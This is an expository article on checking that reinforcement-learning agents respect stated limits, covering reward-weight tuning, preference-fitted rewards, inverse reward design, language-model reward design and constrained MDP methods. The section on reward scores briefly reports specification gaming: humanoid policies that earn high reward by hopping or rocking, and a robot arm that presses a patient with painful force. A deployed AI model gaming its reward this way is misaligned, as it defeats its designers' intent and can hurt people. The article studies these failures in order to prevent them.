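# Verifying that a planning agent's behaviour satisfies stated preferences or constraints

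## How well does tuning reward weights work?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, the reward being a number that a formula assigns to each step of its behaviour. A designer usually wants several things at once (arrive soon, hit nobody, keep the battery charged) and has to fold them into that one number. The standard way is a weighted sum:

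$$\text{reward} = \text{task reward} - w_1 \cdot (\text{violation 1}) - w_2 \cdot (\text{violation 2}) - \dots$$

Each violation term equals 1 on a step where the agent does the unwanted thing and 0 otherwise. Each $w$ is a reward weight, the penalty per violation. The formula doesn't set the weights, so the designer guesses them, trains a policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) and watches how it behaves. The designer then adjusts the weights and retrains until the behaviour looks right.

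### A weight is a price

For example, a delivery robot might have two routes to its destination. The short route runs through a corridor and is six minutes faster, but the robot has a collision on 10% of trips there, compared with 1% on the long route. Its owner requires a collision rate of at most 5%, and tries to achieve this with a reward that subtracts 1 for each minute taken and $w$ for each collision.

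The long route takes six minutes longer per trip and avoids 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 collisions on average, so it earns more expected reward when $0.09w > 6$, or $w > 6/0.09 \approx 66.7$. As $w$ rises past that value, the robot switches from always taking the corridor to always taking the long route. An owner who tries weights of 20, 40 and 60 sees no change in the robot's behaviour, but at 70 the collision rate drops from 10% to 1%.

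At $w = 70$ the robot complies, but the owner has specified only an exchange rate of one collision for 70 minutes of delay, not the 5% limit. Suppose someone clears clutter from the corridor, so that the robot collides there on 8% of trips instead of 10%. The long route now avoids only 0.07 collisions per trip, the switching point rises to 6/0.07 (about 85.7), and a robot with $w = 70$ takes the corridor. Making the corridor safer has therefore raised the robot's collision rate from 1% to 8%, which is above the limit.

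A larger weight helps up to a point. With $w = 150$, the robot uses the corridor only while the risk there is below 1% + 6/150 = 5%, which happens to match the limit exactly for this pair of routes. If the detour added twelve minutes instead of six, the same weight would let the robot use a corridor with a risk of up to 9%. With a weight of 1,000 and the original six-minute detour, the robot would avoid a corridor with a 2% risk, even though that is within the limit. The right weight depends on the building's travel times and risks, so the owner must already know these or discover them by repeated training.

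### Searching for weights on a grid

Trial and error quickly finds a suitable weight when there is only one weight and two routes. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well tuning works as the number of weights grows. Their agent had to cross an arena to a goal, in a simulation meant to resemble the design of video-game characters. It also had to look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. They gave each rule a penalty weight and tried seven values for each weight, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward. They trained an agent for three million steps at every combination of weights and scored it over 1,000 episodes.

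With the marker rule alone, all 7 weights produced a compliant agent, and many of those agents also navigated well. With the marker and lava rules together, 2 of 49 combinations produced an agent that both complied and performed well. With all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did. The lava rule's weight is harder to set than the marker rule's because avoiding lava interferes with reaching the goal. If the penalty is too small, the agent ignores it, and if it is too big, the agent neglects the goal.

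Seven values per weight make a coarse grid, and good settings may well lie between its points. Deep reinforcement learning (which trains a neural network) isn't guaranteed to find the best policy for its reward, so a run can also fail with the right weights. Roy and colleagues were arguing for an alternative, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights during training, so they had some reason to show a case where manual search does badly. Still, the largest search used about a billion training steps without success, and an engineer in that position can't tell whether the grid missed the good weights or the training failed to make use of them.

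### What experts do by hand

People tuning reward weights use their intuitions about which numbers are sensible rather than searching on a grid. Booth, Knox and colleagues tested how good those intuitions are in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023). They first surveyed 24 practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. They then watched 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, design rewards this way for an hour each.

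The task was set in a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on every step, and it should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward made up of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise is correct, and every available algorithm could learn from it, but 97% of participants wrote something more elaborate.

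Booth and colleagues checked each submitted reward by computing a near-optimal policy for it directly, so that luck in training wouldn't affect the results, and comparing that policy's results with those of the correct reward. Of the 30 rewards, 25 passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners and 14 passed when they were in opposite corners. So 53% of the experts had written a reward that failed to encode the task in at least some layouts.

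The fall from 25 to 14 reflects the same problem as the delivery robot's. One participant set the reward at −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of these, and 1 for being neither. These rewards work when the water is near the food. When it is far away, the best policy is to stay at the water, hungry, and collect 0.5 a step, because a trip to the food risks a long, thirsty walk back at −0.05 a step. The participant had tested the rewards only on the layouts that came up.

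What the participants said aloud helps explain why people with this much training got four numbers wrong. Booth and colleagues coded all of it and found that 83% had ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed and assigned numbers in that order. Only 30% remarked on how reward accumulates. A learning algorithm maximises the total over time, so a modest reward for a mediocre condition can add up to a large total if the agent can stay in it. One participant assigned 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry, which made it optimal to drink indefinitely.

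Another problem concerned the learning algorithm more than the task. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 (68%) had discarded an earlier reward that did clearly better under at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting, meaning that the designer tunes the numbers to one training set-up. They also ran 5,196 rewards through the same simple learner with different settings. Changing the discount factor (the number below 1 by which the learner shrinks later rewards) from 0.99 to 0.8 produced a ranking of the rewards that had almost no correlation with the original ranking (0.07, where 1 means the same order). Weights that a designer has found to give compliant behaviour are therefore tuned to one learner, and an engineer who later changes the learner has to repeat the search.

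Professionals don't design rewards in an hour for an unfamiliar toy problem, and one grid is a small sample of tasks. Published rewards are a useful comparison because their designers had months. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight sanity checks to the rewards in 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars, most of them from leading robotics and machine-learning venues. Most of the rewards failed the first three checks.

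The first check is for reward shaping, which is extra reward for behaviour that the designer thinks will lead to good results, on top of the reward for the results themselves. Some forms of shaping provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a designer has to choose them deliberately. Knox and colleagues judged that 13 of the 19 publications shaped their rewards, with bonuses or penalties for behaviour such as keeping to the middle of the lane, overtaking and steering straight. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian room. The second check is whether the reward ranks two drives the way people would when people clearly agree. The third is to find indifference points, which are trades where two options get equal reward, and judge whether anyone would accept them. (For the delivery robot at $w = 70$, a 10% chance of a collision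 is equivalent to exactly seven minutes.) Knox and colleagues concede that separating shaping from "true" reward involves judgement. They also examined only the reward formulas, so their result shows how often specialists set bad trade-offs but doesn't show how often a car then did something bad.

### Fitting weights to comparisons

Most of this difficulty comes from asking people for numbers. People are better at saying which of two things they prefer, and several methods start from these comparisons.

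One of them keeps the human tuner and improves the feedback. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient scores a set of weights without training an agent at all. An expert looks at pairs of trajectories (recorded runs of some agent) and picks the better one in each pair. The candidate reward ranks the same pairs by total discounted reward. The coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

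Here $P$ is the number of pairs on which the reward and the expert agree, and $Q$ is the number on which they disagree. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only under the expert's ranking. The result ranges from −1 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement). A reward that ranks 12 of 15 pairs as the expert does, with no ties, scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

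In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners, all with advanced degrees, to tune the eight reward weights of a simulated lunar lander. All 11 saw 15 pairs of clips, the expert's choice in each pair, and the total reward their current weights gave each clip. Six also saw the coefficient, updated after every change. Agents trained on those six people's final weights landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The six also reported about 30% less mental workload.

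This is a large difference, but it comes from very few people. For the five participants without the coefficient, Muslimani and colleagues report a mean success rate of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.20. Since a success rate must lie between 0 and 1, those figures are almost impossible unless one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's almost never did. The study therefore compares roughly one success in five with four in six. The difference is significant in the published test (p = 0.042, one-sided), but it probably would not have been if one more participant in the smaller group had happened to succeed. The size of the effect is also a little surprising, because the people without the coefficient could have worked out the agreement from the totals on their screens. Perhaps a single figure that moves up or down is much easier to use as a guide. Participants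 adjusted their weights about 44 times with the coefficient and about 50 times without it, so it saved little labour.

A designer who has the expert's choices can also skip the tuning and solve for the weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, set out the geometry. Describe each trajectory by a list $x$ of measured outcomes (minutes, collisions, cost) and let its reward be $w \cdot x$, the weighted sum. If a person prefers trajectory A to trajectory B, the true weights must satisfy

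$$w \cdot (x_A - x_B) \ge 0.$$

All the weight vectors that satisfy this lie in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary through the origin. Each answer rules out the weights on the other side, and after many answers the remaining region is a polytope, a region with flat faces, that contains exactly the weights consistent with all the person's answers. Shi and Knox construct hypothetical pairs instead of waiting for informative ones to turn up. They choose each pair so that its boundary passes through the centre of the remaining region, which means either answer removes a large part of it. The number of questions then grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights times the logarithm of the precision required.

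For the delivery robot, the only unknown is $w$, the number of minutes of delay that the owner considers as bad as a collision, so the procedure reduces to repeatedly halving an interval. If the owner would rather have the parcel an hour late than have a collision, $w$ is at least 60. If they would rather have a collision than have the parcel two hours late, $w$ is at most 120. The robot's choice of route changes at 66.7, so these two answers don't yet determine the route. More questions will, but suppose that they settle on 65. The robot will then drive down the 10% corridor, which agrees with every comparison the owner made but breaks the 5% limit they also stated. An owner can sincerely hold both views, since people don't normally derive their limits from how they weigh delays against collisions.

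Shi and Knox present a method and an analysis but ran no experiment with people. Their analysis assumes that every answer is correct. If a user gives one careless reply about a hypothetical trip, the resulting half-space cut can remove the true weights from the region, and no later answer can restore them.

Muslimani and colleagues propose a way to learn from comparisons that tolerates mistakes. The coefficient itself jumps whenever a pair changes order, which makes it useless for the gradual adjustments by which neural networks learn, so they smooth it. Their version, Soft-TAC, is the average over all pairs of

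$$y \cdot \tanh\big(\alpha\,(G_1 - G_2)\big),$$

where $G_1$ and $G_2$ are the total rewards of the two trajectories, $y$ is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 if the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply the curve bends. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so a pair that the model gets badly wrong adds no more than a fixed amount to the loss. Under the usual alternative, the cross-entropy loss, the cost of a confident error keeps growing, and a handful of mislabelled pairs can drag the weights a long way.

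The Soft-TAC loss has two proven properties in the limit of very large $\alpha$. If the labels contain no errors and some reward in the family agrees with all of them, then the rewards that minimise the loss are exactly those that agree with every comparison. This condition can fail, because there are preferences that no reward function can express. If the labels do contain errors, the best reward stays the same as long as each pair is more likely to have the right label than the wrong one. In tests on the lunar lander and two simulated robots, rewards learned with Soft-TAC did as well as or better than those learned with cross-entropy, and in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 they produced more clearly distinct driving styles.

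In these theorems, a reward succeeds if it is human-aligned, which Muslimani and colleagues define as ordering the pairs in the data set as the person did. The policy an agent later learns from that reward may produce trajectories unlike any in the data set, and the theorems don't cover those. If no clip shows the robot in the corridor, a reward can order every pair as the owner did and still treat one collision as equal to 20 minutes.

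### Treating the written reward as evidence

An alternative to replacing the designer's numbers with comparisons is to keep the numbers but take them less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that a designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks it in those situations. The written reward is therefore good evidence of what the designer wants there, but poor evidence of what they want elsewhere.

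They turn this into a probability model. Let $w^*$ be the weights that express what the designer really wants and $\tilde w$ the weights that the designer wrote down. The model assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta \cdot V(\tilde w, w^*)\big),$$

where $V(\tilde w, w^*)$ is how well an agent that follows $\tilde w$ does in the training environment, by the standard of $w^*$. The constant $\beta$ expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule turns the formula round and gives a probability for each possible $w^*$ after seeing $\tilde w$. All the weights that would have led to the same behaviour in the training environment come out about equally likely, whichever of them the designer happened to write. The agent then draws a sample of these weights and chooses the plan whose worst result across the sample is best.

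"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of a gridworld whose designer plans for dirt, grass and a target, and tests the reward on a map with only those. The agent is then deployed on a map that is 5% lava. An agent that takes the written reward literally drives through the lava, because nothing in the reward penalises it. The inverse-design agent allows that the true weight on lava could be anything, including very negative, and goes around. It also did better than the literal agent when lava had no label and appeared only as an unfamiliar pattern in 50 sensor readings. However, every method struggled when the reward relied on a classifier trained only on the three familiar terrains.

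The delivery robot shows why the idea is attractive. The owner wrote 70 when the corridor's risk was 10%, but any weight above 66.7 would have produced the same trips, so the robot should read 70 as "more than about 67". When the risk falls to 8%, weights of 67 and 200 lead to different routes, and a robot that plans for the worst of the possible weights stays on the long route and still complies. But nothing the owner said determines how cautious the robot is. The risk at which it starts avoiding a corridor depends on the largest weight the model allows, and if that is 1,000, the robot will avoid a corridor with a 2% risk. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same point about their own method, noting that an agent that avoids everything unfamiliar would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava.

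Inverse reward design also assumes that the designer's reward is approximately right in the training environment. A later experiment by Booth and colleagues gives this assumption mixed support. Many participants wrote rewards that worked in an easy layout and failed in a hard one, as inverse reward design assumes. But 5 of the 30 failed in the easy layout too. The errors also had a common cause, whereas the 2017 model treats errors as unsystematic: people set a reward for each condition separately and forgot about the total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated their designer and left studies with people for later.

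### Handing the loop to a language model

Recent methods use a language model to automate the whole tuning cycle. The model reads a description of the task, often with the simulator's source code, and writes several reward functions as short programs. Software trains an agent on each function and reports the results to the model, which revises the functions. In one run of Eureka, a 2024 method of this kind, agents trained on the first eight rewards for a button-pressing task had success rates from 0% to 89%.

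*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, introduces BIRD, a benchmark for comparing such methods under equal conditions. The researchers tested six published methods on simulated robot tasks from four collections, using Claude Opus 5 to write all the rewards. REvolve, which keeps a population of competing rewards instead of a single winner, performed best on three of the four collections. The other five methods were hard to tell apart.

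The researchers then took 30 design choices, some from the literature and some their own, and switched each on in turn across nine tasks. Four clearly helped. Two were giving the language model a summary of the feedback instead of the raw material, and giving it the last four turns of its own work. The other two were ranking candidate rewards by actual success at the task, and keeping the version of each agent that scored best under its own reward during training. Most of the other choices, including most of the researchers' own, made no clear difference.

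More rounds brought diminishing returns. The researchers' explanation is that most of the programs were weighted sums, and after the first round the language model mainly adjusted the coefficients. The participants in Booth's study did the same with fewer resources.

To check that the resulting agents did what the tasks intended, two of the researchers rated 257 clips for whether the agent completed the task and did so naturally, without knowing which method had produced each clip. The clearest result comes from HumanoidBench, where a simulated humanoid has to walk or crawl. Of 67 policies there, 9 earned more than 75% of the reference reward (the hand-written reward that comes with the benchmark), and the raters found all 9 unnatural. The researchers then scripted two policies, one that hops backwards and one that rocks in place, and these earned a comparable reward. The fault therefore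 lies in the reference reward, since the scripted policies involved no learning algorithm.

Only two raters judged naturalness, both authors who knew the study's purpose, and they agreed only moderately across all the tasks. For the humanoids, though, 70 of 73 ratings were at the bottom of the scale. A stronger objection is that naturalness was not part of the stated task, so the nine policies broke no written requirement. That objection is harder to apply to a robot arm in another collection, whose task was to scratch a patient's itch. It earned at least 75% of its reference reward, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

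Without a task score, a method can have a model judge the agents from video frames (in these experiments, the same Claude Opus 5 that wrote the rewards), but judging success by watching may be unreliable. Human ratings of completion matched the benchmark's own measure well on simple table-top manipulation (a rank correlation of 0.78), but poorly on the care tasks (0.36) and the humanoids (0.26), where success depends on forces and speeds that are hard to see. The model judge was about as accurate as the humans on poor agents, but its average error nearly doubled on high-scoring ones, to about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The judge is therefore least reliable when choosing among the best candidates, which is the choice that determines what gets deployed.

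### What a high score says about compliance

DeepMind (2020) describes specification gaming as an agent exploiting a loophole in its specification at the expense of the intended outcome, and blames the specification, not the learning algorithm. The hopping humanoid fits that description. The delivery robot is more ordinary and more worrying, because it exploits no loophole and simply incurs the penalty its owner set.

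With $w = 70$ and the original corridor, and with time counted from the duration of the short trip, the long route scores −6 − 0.7 = −6.7 on average and the corridor scores −7.0. The compliant policy beats the violating one by 0.3, the value of eighteen seconds. A learner that ends up within half a minute of the best possible score may have found either policy, and the owner cannot tell which from the score alone. After the corridor's risk falls to 8%, the corridor scores −5.6 and the long route still scores −6.7. The robot's average score therefore rises by 1.1 when it starts to break the limit, and an owner who tracks average reward will see the violation as an improvement.

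This happens because a gain in one term of a weighted sum can offset a loss in another, and the total does not show when it has. More training or a better learner does not help, since both only optimise the same total more effectively. Better weights do help, and most of the methods above are ways of finding them. When these methods work, they produce a reward that matches a person's comparisons, or one whose best policy is right in the layouts that somebody checked, but neither guarantees a limit on how often the robot collides. To know whether the 5% limit holds, the owner has to estimate the collision rate separately from the reward, and do so again whenever the building, the weights or the learning algorithm changes.

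## Can an algorithm set the weights so that a constraint is met?

A constrained Markov decision process keeps a limit, such as the 5% limit on the delivery robot's collisions, in the problem itself instead of turning it into a price. An ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward for every step, and the agent always sees the current state. A constrained MDP adds costs, each with a limit, and asks for

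$$\max_\pi V(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi) \le d_i \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, m.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $V(\pi)$ is the reward it earns on average, $C_i(\pi)$ is the average amount of the $i$-th cost it incurs, $d_i$ is the limit on that cost, and $m$ is the number of limits.

Suppose the robot's short route through the corridor takes 4 minutes and the long route takes 10. $V$ is then minus the average trip time, $C$ is the share of trips with a collision, and $d$ is 0.05. A policy may be random, so suppose the robot takes the corridor with probability $p$. It collides on $0.10p + 0.01(1-p)$ of its trips, which is within the 5% limit when $p \le 4/9$. The corridor is faster, so the best compliant policy takes it with probability 4/9. The average trip then takes (4/9)·4 + (5/9)·10 = 7.33 minutes.

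### The multiplier update

Learning algorithms don't usually solve for $p$ directly. Most fold the limits back into a single formula, the Lagrangian:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = V(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i \,\big(C_i(\pi) - d_i\big).$$

Each $\lambda_i$ is a number of at least zero, called a multiplier. While the multipliers stay fixed, the terms $\lambda_i d_i$ are constants, and maximising $L$ means maximising a weighted sum of reward and penalties. A multiplier is therefore a reward weight of the familiar kind, but an algorithm sets it. After measuring the cost $\hat C_i$ of the current policy, the algorithm applies

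$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_i + \eta\,(\hat C_i - d_i)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight goes up while the agent exceeds the limit and comes down while it has room to spare. Methods that alternate between improving the policy and updating the multipliers are called primal-dual or Lagrangian methods.

There is a good theoretical reason to expect this to work. For any choice of multipliers, the largest achievable value of $L$ is at least as high as the reward of the best compliant policy, because a compliant policy loses nothing from the penalty terms. The dual problem is to find the lowest of these upper bounds. Strong duality means that this lowest bound equals the best compliant policy's reward.

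The robot example has this property. Always taking the corridor gives $L = -4 - 0.05\lambda$, and always taking the long route gives $L = -10 + 0.04\lambda$. The larger of the two is lowest where the lines cross, at $\lambda = 6/0.09 \approx 66.7$. It equals −7.33 there, which is the reward of the best compliant policy.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) extends this to constrained MDPs in general. The usual conditions are that rewards and costs are bounded, that some policy meets every limit by some margin (the Slater condition), and that the agent may use any randomised policy. An agent that picks one of two policies at random can reach any weighted average of their rewards and costs, so the set of achievable combinations is convex and a weighted sum misses none of the best trade-offs. A neural network can represent only some policies, and for those the equality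 holds approximately if the network is flexible enough. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, the equality can fail altogether. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example with a non-zero gap, which disappears when the range of possible probabilities shrinks to a single value.

Even with no gap, the right weight gives the right value for the problem but doesn't determine the policy the owner needs. At $\lambda = 66.7$, the two routes and every mixture of them score equally. The policy with $p = 4/9$ is therefore among the best for that weight, but so is the policy that always drives down the corridor and collides on 10% of trips. At any other weight, one route scores better than the other, and the robot always takes it.

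### A problem with no usable weights

The robot's owner can set the weight at 70 and accept ten-minute trips, but some problems don't allow such a compromise. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that has to monitor two regions, $R_1$ and $R_2$, spending at least a third of its time in each and as much of the rest as possible at a base, $R_0$. From the base it must move to one of the regions. From a region it can stay or return to the base.

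In the solution, the agent chooses between its two available moves with equal probability at every step, and in the long run it spends a third of its time in each place. It can't spend more time at the base because it must spend the other two thirds in the regions.

A designer who uses a weighted reward pays the agent 1 for a step at the base, $\lambda_1$ for a step in $R_1$ and $\lambda_2$ for a step in $R_2$. These are the possibilities, leaving out the ones that only swap the two regions:

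| Weights | What earns the most | Time in the regions |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 1 | Returning to the base at every chance | The regions share half the time, so at least one gets a quarter or less |
| $\lambda_1$ above 1 and above $\lambda_2$ | Staying in $R_1$ | $R_2$ gets none |
| Equal and above 1 | Staying in whichever region the agent reaches first | The other region gets none |
| $\lambda_1 = 1$, $\lambda_2$ below 1 | Any behaviour that avoids $R_2$ | $R_2$ gets none |
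| Both equal to 1 | Anything | Anything |

Only the last row, where both weights are 1, allows the coin-tossing policy. That policy ties with every other policy there, including the ones that never leave $R_1$, so the reward carries no information about the task.

This example is tiny, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that the difficulty is widespread. An MDP without constraints always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained MDP often has only randomised ones. In those cases, the reward with the optimal multipliers is maximised by a randomised policy that solves the constrained problem and also by a deterministic one that does not, so maximising that reward does not favour the randomised policy.

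### Why the last policy may break the limit

The multiplier update has the same limitation, because every policy it produces is optimal for some fixed set of weights. Suppose the delivery robot starts with $\lambda = 0$ and $\eta = 100$, and makes enough trips in each round to measure its collision rate exactly. A round in the corridor raises $\lambda$ by 100 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 5, and a round on the long route lowers it by 4. The robot uses the corridor for the first fourteen rounds, which raises $\lambda$ to 70. After that, $\lambda$ cycles through 70, 66, 71, 67, 63, 68, 64, 69 and 65.

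In each cycle of nine rounds, the robot takes the corridor in the four rounds when $\lambda$ is below 66.7 and the long route in the other five. Its collision rate over the cycle is exactly 5% and its average trip takes 7.33 minutes, so the algorithm has found the solution on average, but none of the nine policies is itself the solution. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary round and installs the current policy has a four-in-nine chance of installing one that collides on 10% of trips.

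Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a standard primal-dual method on the monitoring problem for 400,000 short episodes and saw the same switching. The multiplier for $R_1$ passed 1 at about episode 382,000, but the policy changed only at about episode 390,000 because the learner had to relearn its behaviour. The multiplier kept rising during this delay, which makes the swings larger.

### Averaging the policies or smoothing the ties

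One remedy is to save every policy from training and draw one at random for use. The guarantees for primal-dual methods usually apply to this mixture. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, raise two objections. First, the designer has to store all the policies, which takes a lot of storage when each is a neural network. Averaging the networks' parameters instead doesn't average their behaviour. Second, the limit holds only on average over the random draw. If nine buildings each draw one of the robot's nine policies and keep it, the collision rate across all of them may be 5%, but the rate in a building that drew the corridor policy is 10%. Drawing a new policy before every trip would avoid this.

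Lu and colleagues make the final policy itself reliable by changing the reward so that ties disappear. They add a bonus of $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. With the bonus, each setting of the multipliers has a single best policy, and that policy changes gradually as the multipliers move. For the robot, the odds of taking the corridor become

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \exp\!\left(\frac{6 - 0.09\lambda}{\tau}\right).$$

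With $\tau = 1$, a multiplier of about 69.1 gives $p = 4/9$ and a collision rate of 5%. A small error in the multiplier now changes the rate only slightly, to 4.8% at $\lambda = 70$ or 5.5% at $\lambda = 66.7$. With the original reward, $\lambda = 66.7$ would have allowed any rate from 1% to 10%.

The bonus also rewards randomness where it hurts performance, so $\tau$ has to be small, which slows learning. Lu and colleagues prove that a version with one policy update per multiplier update gets within an error of $\varepsilon$ after a number of updates that grows as $1/\varepsilon^{3.5}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the error takes about eleven times as many updates. Many earlier guarantees for a final policy applied to only one constraint or assumed that the agent might start in any state, but Lu and colleagues need neither restriction. Their proofs cover problems small enough to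 list in a table and simple policies built from fixed features, but not the deep networks that most practitioners train.

### Keeping the multiplier at run time

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues accept the switching and use it. During training, their agent receives the multipliers as an extra part of the state and learns the best behaviour for every value they might take. The agent updates the multipliers only after deployment. It acts for a stretch of time, compares what it has done with the requirements, adjusts the multipliers and carries on. Each multiplier then records how far the agent has fallen behind on a requirement.

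The theorem assumes that some policy meets every requirement with room to spare, that no single step can miss or exceed its requirement by more than a fixed amount $B$, and that the results in each stretch are an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. If the agent also acts optimally for the current multipliers, its running averages meet all the requirements in the long run with probability one, and its expected reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the best possible. The guarantee on the requirements applies to each individual run, unlike the mixture's guarantee.

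The algorithm can take many trips to meet the constraint. If the robot updates $\lambda$ after every trip with $\eta = 1$, then $B$ is 0.95 and the theorem limits the lost time to 0.45 minutes per trip. But $\lambda$ starts at 0 and rises by only 0.05 per corridor trip on average, so the robot makes about 1,300 trips with a 10% collision rate before it first tries the long route. A larger $\eta$ shortens this phase but weakens the bound on lost time. The owner could also start $\lambda$ near 67.

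The method does handle the cleared corridor, where the fixed weight of 70 failed. When the risk there falls from 10% to 8%, the robot still switches routes at $\lambda = 66.7$, because nobody has retrained it. Each corridor trip now raises $\lambda$ by 0.03 on average instead of 0.05, so the robot takes the corridor more often, on 4 trips in 7. Its trips are faster on average, and its collision rate stays at 5%.

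In an experiment with a continuous space, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues required an agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four separate regions. They ran the trained agent 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. The test was fairly easy, because the requirements add up to half of the agent's time and no other reward competed with them. The results support the claim about compliance, but without another reward the experiment couldn't test the claim about near-optimal reward.

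### Counting costs within a run

A multiplier responds to the average over past behaviour. An agent that must keep a total within a limit in every run, such as the battery charge it uses in a shift, must track how much it has used so far. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) adds this running total to the state. A run keeps its full reward unless its total cost $D$ exceeds the limit $c_{\max}$, in which case it loses $\lambda D$.

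They then work out how large the penalty $\lambda$ has to be. Let $\Psi^*$ be the best average reward when the agent ignores the limit, and $\overline\Psi$ the best average reward when every run must respect it. Any policy that is optimal for the penalised reward exceeds the limit with probability at most $\alpha$ if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\Psi^* - \overline\Psi}{\alpha \, c_{\max}}.$$

For example, suppose a robot may use 100 units of charge per shift. It could deliver 40 parcels if it ignored the battery, and 34 if it made sure never to overrun. To keep overruns to at most 1% of shifts, we can set $\lambda$ to at least 6/(0.01 × 100) = 6. The penalty for an overrun is then at least 6 × 100 = 600 parcels' worth of reward. Overrunning can gain at most 6 parcels a shift compared with the cautious policy, so an optimal policy overruns on at most 1 shift in 100.

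A similar bound applies to a limit on average use. It replaces $\alpha\,c_{\max}$ with the gap between $c_{\max}$ and the most that compliant runs can contribute to the average. If that contribution is at most 90 units, the gap is 10 and a penalty of 0.6 is enough. With an infinite penalty, the optimal policy never overruns.

The weight now only has to be large enough, rather than exactly right. However, the argument requires a policy that respects the limit in every run. The robot has no such policy for collisions, because even the long route has a 1% risk of one. If the owner demanded zero collisions, the robot would face an infinite penalty on either route. Also, $\Psi^*$ and $\overline\Psi$ are unknown until someone solves the problem, and a penalty far above the bound can make learning harder.

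Jiang and colleagues tested the method on an 8-by-8 grid where the short route to the goal runs through pits that add cost, and they limited the average cost to 2. Both of their agents came within the limit after about 1,000 episodes. Two earlier constrained-learning methods did not, and one had an average cost more than twice the limit. Three penalties, the largest ten times the smallest, all worked well, but a penalty a thousand times smaller than the lowest of them had almost no effect. The algorithms adjust the penalty during training, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that its starting value and minimum may need tuning for each environment.

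### Four meanings of keeping to a limit

These methods give different assurances about the same number:

| When the limit applies | What a 5% collision limit then means |
|---|---|
| On average over runs | The rate is 5% across many robots, and a particular robot may have 10% |
| In the long run | Each robot's own rate settles at 5% or below, after any number of bad weeks |
| During training | The excess collisions that the robot accumulates while it learns stay below a stated bound |
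| In every run | No robot exceeds the limit over any shift |

Whether a constraint is met also depends on how the designer adds up the costs, and many algorithms discount later ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that behaves perfectly for 1,000 steps and then breaks a rule on every step forever has a discounted cost of about 0.004% of the maximum, even though its long-run violation rate is 100%.

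*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) deals with long-run averages and with compliance during training. The agent has to learn the transition probabilities as it goes. Like the agents of Jiang and colleagues, it carries its accumulated violation in its state, and the penalty for a further violation grows with that total up to a cap. The penalty then acts much like a multiplier, but the reward formula never changes, which makes the learning easier to analyse. With high probability, both the total violation and the reward lost after $T$ steps grow no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. Between step 10,000 and step 1,000,000, the bound on the total grows tenfold, so the bound on the average violation per step falls tenfold. Later caution can offset early violations in this total, so a small total doesn't rule out collisions early in training.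 The algorithm must also be given, in advance, the margin by which some policy satisfies the constraint, and it works only for problems with a manageable number of states.

A requirement that must hold on every run needs different treatment. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, point out that a positive limit on average cost makes sense for wear or energy but little sense for hitting people. Since costs can't be negative, an average of zero means that violations have probability zero, so a constrained MDP can express the requirement by setting the limit to 0. But then no policy can have an average cost below the limit, so the Slater condition fails. The measured cost can't be below the limit either, so the multiplier can rise but never fall, and an unlucky stretch in training raises the penalty permanently.

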